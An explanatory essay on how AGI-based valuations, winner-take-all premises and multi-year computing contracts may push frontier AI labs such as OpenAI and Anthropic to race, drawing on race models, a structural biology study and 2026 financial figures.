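# How AGI-based valuations affect frontier AI labs' incentives to race

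## What an AGI-based valuation is and what the labs are worth

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. By late 2026 investors were paying prices that valued each at more than a trillion dollars, although both made an operating loss in the third quarter. Part of the case for these prices is that one lab might build AI that can do most of the work people now do, and that the first lab to do so might keep most of the profits. A lab that accepts this case, or whose investors do, has something to lose by slowing down, so people who study AI safety take an interest in how the labs raise money.

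Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. It has no generally agreed definition, as Hindustan Times noted in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails* when OpenAI released that model in September 2026. OpenAI defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's president, Greg Brockman, thought people might later date the arrival of AGI to about the time of GPT-6 astra, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

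Investors don't need to resolve that disagreement, because they buy a claim on profits, which depend on how much work the systems take over and who gets paid for it. The more useful term here is transformative AI, which means AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. An AGI-based valuation is a price for a lab that nobody could justify unless the lab had some chance of building AGI or transformative AI.

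Racing means accepting more risk or doing less testing than one would otherwise choose, to avoid falling behind a rival. A lab that would have released the same model on the same day without any competitors is not racing. A lab can slow down in two main ways. In a training pause, it stops training new models but keeps selling its existing ones. In a release delay, it holds a finished model back from customers. A pause doesn't affect this month's sales but puts later models at risk, while a delay gives up income from a model the lab has already paid to train.

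### The two parts of a price

Someone who buys a share in a lab buys a piece of the present business, meaning its subscriptions, its sales to other companies and the ordinary growth of both. The same share also carries a chance at a very large prize. As a rough sum:

price = B + (p × W × s)

B is the value of the lab's current business. W is the total profit that transformative AI would bring, in today's money, and p is the chance that it ever arrives. The last term, s, is the share of that profit the lab can expect to keep.

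The winner-take-all premise, which concerns a lab's share s, is that the first lab to reach a certain capability will keep most of the profits. Nobody knows beforehand who will be first, so on this premise a lab's expected share is roughly its chance of finishing first. Someone can be quite sure that transformative AI is coming and still reject the premise, because rivals might match the leader within months, or competition might push prices down until customers keep most of the gain.

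The AGI part of a lab's value depends heavily on the share of the profits the lab expects to capture. Suppose, using invented figures, that W is $50 trillion and p is 10%. If the lab has a one-in-ten chance of taking all the profits, its AGI part is worth $500 billion. If competition leaves all the labs together with a tenth of the profits, and this lab with a tenth of that, the AGI part falls to $50 billion, even though the belief about the technology is the same.

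### The latest prices and revenues

Funding rounds set the prices of private companies. The usual figure is the post-money valuation, the value that a round implies for the whole company, including the new money. OpenAI's last confirmed valuation is $852 billion, from a $122 billion round announced on 31 March 2026. The newer figure of $1.25 trillion, from a round that began closing in November, comes from unnamed people. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) cites a single source familiar with the matter, and The Rio Times, in *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026), found no written statement from the company. The Rio Times also cautioned that nobody had confirmed that the two figures measure the same thing, so the apparent gain of 47% is rough.

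Within a week the round had reached $15 billion, half of what OpenAI first sought, according to a CNBC report relayed by Asianet Newsable in *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. OpenAI had also sought a higher valuation, $1.4 trillion according to CNBC and $1.5 trillion according to two investors. The revenue figures are also second-hand. Interfax-Ukraine reported in *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* that third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, up about 50% from the second quarter, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion in stock compensation.

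Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, so its share price is public, but its valuation depends on which shares are counted. At the offer price of $83, The Tech Portal valued the company at about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, and at about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which also counts options and other claims that can become shares.

News reports use both counts without stating which. When the stock opened at $111.50, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported a value of more than $2 trillion, which is correct only on the fully diluted count. When the stock reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* (CNA) reported a value of roughly $1.63 trillion, which counts only existing shares. The share price rose by about a tenth between the two reports, but the reported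 value fell by about a fifth. On the fully diluted count, the December price values Anthropic at about $2.2 trillion.

Anthropic's revenue figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because they come from its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before listing its shares. Revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). In the third quarter, revenue was $16.96 billion and the operating loss was $567 million.

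xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, has no price of its own. It merged in February 2026 with Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company SpaceX, in a deal that Nairametrics, in *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026), put at $1.25 trillion. (That this equals OpenAI's reported valuation is a coincidence.) SpaceX listed its shares in June, and by 20 October its market value was about $2 trillion, as The Business Times reported in *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*.

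The revenue of SpaceX's AI segment is just as hard to attribute to a lab. Most of it comes from renting out computing capacity to companies such as Anthropic and Google, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. Gulf News's *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3* lists the coding company Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, among the other causes of the segment's growth. SpaceX collects rent from several labs whichever of them is ahead, so much of this business doesn't depend on Grok finishing first.

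Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a small lab that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded in 2024. It had no product or revenue when the chipmaker Nvidia took a stake in July 2026, as Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. The two companies confirmed the investment but did not disclose the amount. Globes, in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), put it at about $5 billion. SSI's last known valuation was $32 billion in April 2025, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. The Decoder, in *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, put the valuation at roughly $30 billion.

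| Lab | Latest price | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Confirmed or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | About $10 billion | Price and revenue both reported, by Asianet Newsable and Interfax-Ukraine; last confirmed price $852 billion |
| Anthropic | About $1.5 trillion fully diluted at the $83 offer price; about $2.2 trillion at the 3 December price | $16.96 billion | Share price and revenue confirmed; fully diluted value at $83 from The Tech Portal, December value calculated from it |
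| xAI, within SpaceX | None of its own; all of SpaceX about $2 trillion (October 2026) | $7.56 billion for the whole AI segment | Confirmed for SpaceX; no figure for xAI alone |
| Safe Superintelligence | $32 billion (April 2025) | None known | Price reported; Nvidia's later stake confirmed, its size reported by Globes |

### Why the AGI part is hard to see

With the labs' revenues at their present size, subtracting the value of a lab's current business from its price no longer gives a usable estimate of how much of that price is for AGI. When the labs sold very little, the subtraction left almost the whole price.

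A high ratio of price to revenue may reflect fast growth rather than expectations of AGI. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is about 31 times its annualized third-quarter revenue of about $40 billion. Anthropic's multiple, fully diluted at its offer price, is about 22. Cognition, which sells an AI programming tool called Devin, raised money in late 2026 at a valuation of $78 billion, with annualized revenue of a little over $1.4 billion, according to Mint's *AI Coding Startup Cognition Valued at $78 Billion in New Round*. That is a multiple of about 55. One of its lead investors attributed the price to the size and growth of the AI coding market and did not mention AGI. Cognition's annualized revenue had been $900 million as recently as September, and growth that fast can support a high multiple by itself.

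A sceptic could fairly answer that Cognition's investors are also betting on ever better models. This makes the subtraction harder still, because the two parts of the price overlap. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%* summarised an analysis in which the December share price requires revenue of roughly $1 trillion within a decade. The figure is second-hand and deserves some caution. Starting from about $68 billion a year, it implies growth of around 31% a year for ten years, and Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone. Two investors can pay the same price for a share while interpreting that forecast differently. One may see a very successful software company, while the other may think that no company can sell that much unless its systems do a large part of the work that firms now pay people to do, which would amount to transformative AI.

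Ordinary disagreement about the business is also large enough to hide a sizeable AGI part of the valuation. Early estimates for Anthropic ran from a fair value of $92 a share at the research firm Morningstar to a two-year target of $155 at Melius Research. Across the fully diluted share count, the gap is about $1.1 trillion. Some of it arises because Melius's figure is for two years ahead, but the rest could still include an AGI part of several hundred billion dollars. The market price has moved almost as widely. It touched $73.85 on 25 November and was 65% higher eight days later, and investors are unlikely to have changed their minds about AGI by nearly that much in about a week.

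The price alone cannot show that OpenAI or Anthropic has an AGI-based valuation in the strict sense. The part of the price that reflects expectations of AGI probably isn't zero, given how openly OpenAI's leaders talk about the goal, but any estimate of its size is a guess.

SSI is the clearest case because B is close to nothing. The lab said it would release no product until it had built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. Investors still raised its valuation from $5 billion to $30 billion between funding rounds, with no sales to explain the rise, as JNS reported in *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. James Cham, a partner at a venture firm that had not invested, called the company "super-high risk" but said it could help change the world if it worked, which is the bet that the second half of the formula describes.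 If W is $50 trillion, as in the invented example, a price of $32 billion would be justified by only about one chance in 1,600 of taking all of it.

Even SSI's valuation is not purely a bet on superintelligence. A larger company might buy SSI for its staff and research, and Globes had earlier carried a report that SSI turned down an offer from Meta. Nvidia may recoup its investment through chip sales, which Globes thought likely, so its stake is weak evidence of its beliefs about superintelligence. Globes also reported in late August 2026 that one investor expected SSI's first model within days, so the description of SSI as a lab without a product may not hold after that summer.

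The clear case is also a small one. SSI's last known valuation is about a fortieth of OpenAI's, and the labs with the most capable models are the ones whose AGI part nobody can measure. The argument that AGI-based valuations make labs race therefore has to be tested step by step:

1. **Premise.** Investors or founders believe that the first lab will keep most of the prize.
2. **Price.** That belief raises what investors will pay for a share. It need not make them care which lab wins. Nvidia has put about $30 billion into OpenAI, by CNBC's account, and has also bought shares in Anthropic and SSI.
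3. **Capital raised.** A higher price lets a lab raise more money while giving up less of itself. At $852 billion, OpenAI's $122 billion round amounted to about 14% of the company.
4. **Obligations.** The lab commits itself to spending on the strength of that money. Anthropic has promised about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure.
5. **Decisions about speed.** With those bills ahead, managers train or release sooner, or test less, than they otherwise would.

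Any of these steps can fail to hold. In particular, a lab that could have raised the same money on its sales alone would have the same bills without the AGI premise, and its managers might feel just as much pressure to hurry.

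## How a prize for finishing first changes the price of delay

Competitors cut corners even in models of AI races that have no investors, share prices or computing bills, as long as the winner does much better than everyone else. These models isolate the effect of a winner-take-all prize from financial pressures, but whether real labs race for this reason is disputed.

### A race with nothing but a prize

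Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race between several teams to build the first AI, which they assumed would be very powerful. It works as follows:

1. Chance gives each team a level of capability between zero and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0, which means no precautions, and 1, which means complete safety.
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
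4. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works. At a level of 0.7, the AI works 70% of the time and causes a disaster 30% of the time.
5. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works.

Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. For a company, e can be the fraction of the prize it forfeits by losing, so a lab that accepts the winner-take-all premise has an e close to 1 even if it is on good terms with its rivals.

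The next step is to find the level of safety at which no team would gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs (a Nash equilibrium). The simplest case is one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is better than losing by e, but only if the AI works, so the gain is ε × safety × e/µ. The cost is ε/n, the extra chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and cost are equal when

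safety = µ / (e × n)

with any result above 1 meaning complete safety. For two teams with µ and e both at 1, safety is 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams the figure is 80%. A larger µ makes the race safer, because differences in capability then decide most races and a team gains little by skimping. As µ approaches zero, the teams take no precautions at all.

The result changes when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. If everyone knows everything, the best team always wins, and it can afford only as much safety as its lead allows (the lead divided by e). A leader with a narrow lead therefore takes few precautions. With µ set at 1, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

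| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, which surprised the three researchers. Extra teams increase the danger in this table, but not when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

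The teams in the model skimp on safety even though none of them owes anything to an investor. The size of the prize doesn't appear in the formula, because the payoff for success is always 1. A prize of $5 trillion therefore produces the same behaviour as a prize of $5 million if the loser forfeits the same fraction of it. A higher valuation makes this kind of race more dangerous only if it comes with a wider gap between first and second place, or with a prize that is larger relative to whatever else the team would lose in a disaster.

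### Close followers and distant ones

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses only once. Real competitors watch one another and adjust, which economists have studied for decades in races for patents. They have found that a firm that falls far behind may give up, since further spending is unlikely to win it anything. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, credit this "discouragement of laggards" to patent-race models of the 1980s. The same can happen between states. Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, notes that a competitor that learns it is far behind may cede the prize, which lowers the risk.

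A follower that is close behind may do the opposite. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a dangerous technology at once or wait until they know how to make it safer. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the follower is nearly as capable as the leader, the follower cuts corners on safety for a chance at the lead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can fail to lower the risk, because competitors respond by using more dangerous versions of it.

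On this account, the winner-take-all premise should make a lab three months behind race harder and a lab three years behind more likely to drop out. New investment may still keep the more distant lab in the race.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence of how people play such a game. In each round, paired participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player one step forward. An Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

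In later, exploratory analysis of 338 players, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often, but I would put less weight on this result than the title suggests, because it was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113).

### What a month's delay costs

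To illustrate how a shareholder might price a pause, suppose a lab has a 50% chance of winning a $5 trillion prize, and second place pays nothing. There is also a 10% chance that the winning AI causes a disaster that leaves shareholders with nothing. The shareholders' stake is then worth $5 trillion × 50% × 90%, or $2.25 trillion.

If the lab pauses for a month, its chance of winning falls to 48% and the stake falls to $2.16 trillion, which costs shareholders $90 billion. To restore the original value, that month's pause would have to cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 6.25%, a reduction of more than a third.

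The result is very different if no rival can use the month to get ahead. The same value arrives a month later, and at a discount rate of 10% a year the wait costs about $18 billion. The pause is worth its cost if it cuts the chance of disaster by about 0.7 percentage points.

| Effect of a one-month pause | Cost to shareholders | Cut in the chance of disaster needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning falls to 48% | $90 billion | 3.75 points |
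| Chance of winning falls to 49.5% | $22.5 billion | 0.9 points |
| Same chance of winning, value arrives a month later | $18 billion | 0.7 points |
| Chance falls to 48% and value arrives a month later | $107 billion | 4.5 points |

The two-point fall in the chance of winning is the weakest input. Nobody knows how much a month matters, because the length of the race and its finishing line are both uncertain. If the fall were half a point, the pause would cost a quarter as much.

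The break-even cut depends on how much of its winning chance the lab gives up, here two points out of 50. As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the size of the prize doesn't affect it. The prize matters if the lab has an existing business that a disaster would destroy. If that business is worth $1 trillion whoever wins the race, the cut needed in the first row falls from 3.75 points to about 2.6, because the lab has more to protect and the pause doesn't put the business at risk. The larger the AGI prize's share of a lab's value, the closer the required cut gets to 3.75 points, the figure for a lab with no other business.

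*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes a similar split in a full model. Three labs pass through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. When the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%.

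Gan then asks why a lab would refuse to wait another month when doing so would lower its cumulative hazard (roughly, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe) by 8.3%. Impatience explains very little of this, because the discount rate is only 0.25% a month. Each lab also counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, since the other two labs bear the rest, which triples the effect of impatience to 0.75%. Competition for the prize must explain the remainder of the 8.3%.

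That last step follows partly from how Gan set up the model. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the contest's strength to the value that would make them choose to do so. The result estimates how strong the contest must be if labs race that hard, but it doesn't show whether they do. The contest's share also depends on the assumed danger. Removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule when the full-speed risk is 75%, and 69% when it is 25%. Averaging the results of removing the two forces in each order lowers the contest's share to 65% and 44%, respectively.

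### Harm that shareholders don't pay for

The shareholder's calculation leaves out harm to everyone else because, under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. If a lab caused a disaster that did $20 trillion of damage, the victims could sue it until it had nothing left, but its shareholders wouldn't owe the rest. If the lab in the worked example had to pay the full $20 trillion, the pause would break even by cutting the risk of disaster by about 0.4 percentage points, instead of 3.75.

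The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats such cases as a market failure, in which a product costs less to develop than it costs society. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one.

Competition doesn't reduce every kind of safety work. A chatbot that gives customers false information is a bad product, so a lab that wants customers has good reason to fix it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this point and argues that fierce competition should lead labs to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. It also argues that frontier labs neglect research into rare catastrophes, where the commercial return is much less clear.

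A lab may cut corners on safety even though a catastrophe would destroy it too, which gives its owners every reason to avoid one. The worked example already includes this risk, since the 10% chance of disaster is a 10% chance that the shareholders lose everything. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model by Armstrong and colleagues gives every firm a payoff of zero in a disaster, and the teams still cut corners. Smaller disasters, which might hurt many people but leave the lab in business, would deter it less.

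Fear of a shared disaster can still stop a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about their profits and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. When that risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is moderate, the firms may either race or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, only holding back is stable.

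*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, the first to deploy takes the whole prize, and a catastrophe hurts both equally. The catastrophe is the same whoever deploys first, so it cancels out when a player compares deploying first with letting its rival do so. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't deter either player, and it widens the range of conditions in which they deploy at an expected loss. Tan proposes making the deploying player liable for the harm or sharing the prize with the loser. Capping investors' returns would also narrow the gap between winning and losing.

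The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about whether a pause changes what the rival does. Tan assumes that the race is under way and the rival will deploy regardless, so waiting does not improve safety. In the other model, a firm that pauses can expect its rival to notice and respond. That model also requires the danger to come from getting too far ahead of safety research, so that two firms are safer if they both hold back.

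*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, examines this condition in a model where a firm that stops can't start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they go, and competition for market share raises that limit. In one illustrative example, two firms that always split the market evenly stop at a technology level of about 1.0. If market share depends moderately on being ahead, they can continue to about 3.5, where the risk at any moment is more than two and a half times as high. Racing until disaster can become self-sustaining if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, or if each strongly suspects that the other would never stop. Labs usually have internal models that their rivals can't see, which makes it harder to achieve the case where racing has a limit.

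Another reply is that the lab's shareholders may include pension funds and index funds that own a small part of almost every large company. These funds would lose money on their other shares even in a disaster that spared the lab's own balance sheet. Suppose a fund owns the same fraction of the lab and of other companies that would lose $20 trillion between them in a disaster, and that the rival's AI would carry the original 10% risk. The fund breaks even if the pause cuts the risk from the lab's own AI by about 0.75 percentage points. If the fund also owns the same fraction of the only rival, the rival's gain offsets the lab's $90 billion loss, and the fund bears only the cost of waiting.

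This is a good reason to doubt that all investors want speed. It applies less to founders and employees with most of their wealth in one lab, or to a venture fund whose results depend on a few large wins. Even a perfectly diversified fund has no financial reason to count harm to people who own no shares, or harm that doesn't reduce company profits.

### A measured case from structural biology

Nobody has measured how much safety AI labs give up for speed, but economists have measured something similar in science. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish first. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where researchers deposit their results. It suits the question unusually well because it shows when teams made progress, which teams were working on the same protein at the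 same time, and how well each structure fits the experimental data.

Hill and Stein estimated each project's potential by predicting how many citations the protein structure would receive, using facts that scientists would know before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to involve a race. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

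Important proteins may be harder to work out, but that doesn't seem to explain the lower quality of their structures, because controlling for complexity barely changed Hill and Stein's estimates. They also compared these results with those from structural-genomics consortia, whose federally funded scientists deposit a wide variety of structures as their job and care less about publishing first. About 20% of the consortia's structures appear in a journal, against more than 80% for everyone else. Difficulty should lower quality equally in both groups, but the link between potential and poor quality was weaker in the consortia. In a separate survey experiment across several sciences, researchers said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks when told that a project was very competitive.

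The study supports the claim that a reward for finishing first can lower quality without any pressure from shareholders, even when the reward isn't winner-take-all. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier paper on the same field, found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish. If scientists rush even when losing teams can still publish, it seems reasonable to expect at least some rushing for a prize worth trillions.

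The race among structural biologists doesn't settle how much AI labs would rush. A poor protein structure inconveniences other scientists but doesn't threaten the team that made it, so the biologists had less reason to be careful than a lab that fears a catastrophe. They also worked largely in secret, while AI labs see each other's released models. The damage was also repairable, unlike the AI disasters in the racing models, which allow no second attempt. Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, at about $120,000 per new structure. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

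## How computing contracts turn expected growth into fixed bills

The racing models leave out the money a lab already owes. Frontier labs rent most of their computing power under multi-year contracts, and they owe much of the rent whether or not they use the machines. A lab that slows down still owes that rent and may lose the income it was counting on to pay it.

### From share price to purchase commitment

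A high share price lets a lab raise more cash, which makes its promises believable to suppliers and lenders. Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal, and a private sale of shares to six of its suppliers and partners brought the total to $107.3 billion, about a tenth of the company's value at the offer price.

Anthropic books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* noted, so it commits to buying it before anyone knows how good the next model will be or whether it will be safe to release. One contract, worth about $45 billion over six years, is for Nvidia chips that the data-centre company Nscale expects to switch on in late 2027. Nvidia had not yet shipped the chips when Anthropic and Nscale agreed the deal, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale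 for AI Computing Power*.

Revenue has to grow to meet these bills, and it depends heavily on who has the best model. OpenAI's sales jumped after GPT-6 came out in September 2026, then stalled at about $50 billion a year from the end of September to the end of November, nearly 20% below its outlook for the quarter. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed the stall on the cool reception of the next model, GPT-6.2, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a post hostile to OpenAI that relays the newspaper's figures. In the same report, OpenAI's share of business spending on the two labs rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after GPT-6, then fell back to the mid-30s.

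Anthropic is exposed in the same way. Customers who pay by use, and can therefore leave quickly, supplied 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Its quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes this partly to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'.

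Some of this spending makes sense without a belief in AGI, since Anthropic had more customers than it could serve. But Mowshowitz also interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to build AI that improves itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A lab with that plan will rent far more computing power for research than its current customers need.

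### What Anthropic owes

The largest published total for Anthropic's commitments is more than 16 times the smallest, mostly because the company kept signing contracts and partly because the totals count different things. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) gives the two earliest figures below, and CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* gives the third. Anthropic left the total blank in its first public S-1, filed on 26 October, so Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* added up the named deals.

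| Date | Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $54.6 billion | Hosting and computing contracts that Anthropic can't cancel | Reuters |
| Early 2026 | Over $417 billion | All long-term commitments | Reuters |
| 29 September 2026 | At least $518 billion | Planned spending with six partners over a decade | CNA |
| After 26 October 2026 | $782–807 billion | Named deals, including estimates and upper limits | Tom's Hardware |
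| 2 November 2026 | $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases, running to 2045 | The Tech Portal |
| 10 November 2026 | $900.9 billion | The same, updated | Observer |

The 2 November filing is the best basis for a calculation because it also gives due dates. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reported that $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. About $213.8 billion is less firm, because someone has a right to end the contract or because it depends on conditions such as financing or regulatory approval. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing, and its revenue nearly covered its operating costs in the third quarter.

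Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and SpaceX have very different terms. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and pay the difference if it uses less. It can leave only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, according to Mint's *Explained*.

The SpaceX deal may turn out to be larger, but it is much easier to leave. Under the original terms, which Willison (2026) quoted from SpaceX's S-1, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Later agreements raised the maximum to $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Neither side can cancel during initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Because either side can leave after that, SpaceX, which makes a rival model, could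 also take the capacity back.

### OpenAI's plan to 2030

OpenAI's figures come from presentations that journalists have seen. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the company gave investors a computing target of about $600 billion in February 2026, and that a July presentation put the target at $856 billion. By early December, the Wall Street Journal was reporting around $750 billion through the end of the decade.

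In its July plan for 2026 to 2030, OpenAI expected $840 billion in revenue, with annual sales growing from $36 billion to $350 billion. It planned to spend $262 billion on top of its computing bill, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. That leaves a $278 billion gap for investors and lenders to fill. The $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March would run out by 2028, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*.

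OpenAI can change these plans more easily than contracts, but it is hard to tell how much more easily. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a blog's ledger of signed computing deals, listed $730.4 billion for OpenAI in mid-November, and most of those deals had no published cancellation terms. The ledger listed $671.5 billion for Anthropic and marked $441.7 billion of that as non-cancellable.

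### What six months would cost

Anthropic's figures are good enough for a rough estimate of what a six-month slowdown beginning in October 2026 would cost in cash. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

1. **Computing bills.** The $69.8 billion falls due evenly over the year, which makes $34.9 billion in six months, and Anthropic buys no other capacity. In practice the bills will probably rise through the year.
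2. **Other costs.** These stay at their third-quarter level of about $5.7 billion a quarter. That is total operating costs of $17.5 billion, less computing at 58% of revenue, less a $2 billion charge for matching donations that used no cash. The $5.7 billion probably includes some pay in shares, so it overstates the cash needed.
3. **Growing sales.** In the first case, existing models keep selling and revenue grows by 20% a quarter, less than half the third-quarter rate. This is the least certain assumption.
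4. **Flat sales.** In the second case, Anthropic holds back a new model and revenue stays at $16.96 billion a quarter.
5. **No help.** Anthropic raises no new money, cancels no contracts and resells nothing.
6. **Later bills.** The $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030 includes the first year's $69.8 billion, and the rest falls evenly from October 2027, at about $9.7 billion a month.

| | Training stops, sales keep growing | New model held back, sales flat | Sales stop |
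|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over six months | $44.8 billion | $33.9 billion | $0 |
| Computing bills | $34.9 billion | $34.9 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Other costs | $11.4 billion | $11.4 billion | $11.4 billion |
| Cash used in six months | $1.5 billion | $12.4 billion | $46.3 billion |
| How long $131.8 billion lasts if the case continues | Not exhausted while growth continues | About 30 months | About 15 months |
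| The same with $100 billion from the listing | Not exhausted while growth continues | About 47 months | About 24 months |

Anthropic could cover any of the three cases for six months with the cash it held before listing. Stopping training would cost almost nothing in cash over that time, but it would also save almost nothing, because Anthropic would still owe rent on the idle machines. Lost growth accounts for the difference of about $11 billion between the first two cases. Even a complete halt to sales would use little more than a third of the September reserves.

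The cash used in the flat-sales case is also small compared with what shareholders could lose on paper. Anthropic's fully diluted value at the offer price was $1.5 trillion. If a delayed model made investors cut that valuation by 10%, shareholders would lose $150 billion, about 12 times the cash used. In late 2026, an Anthropic manager worried about a short pause therefore had more reason to worry about the share price than about the bills.

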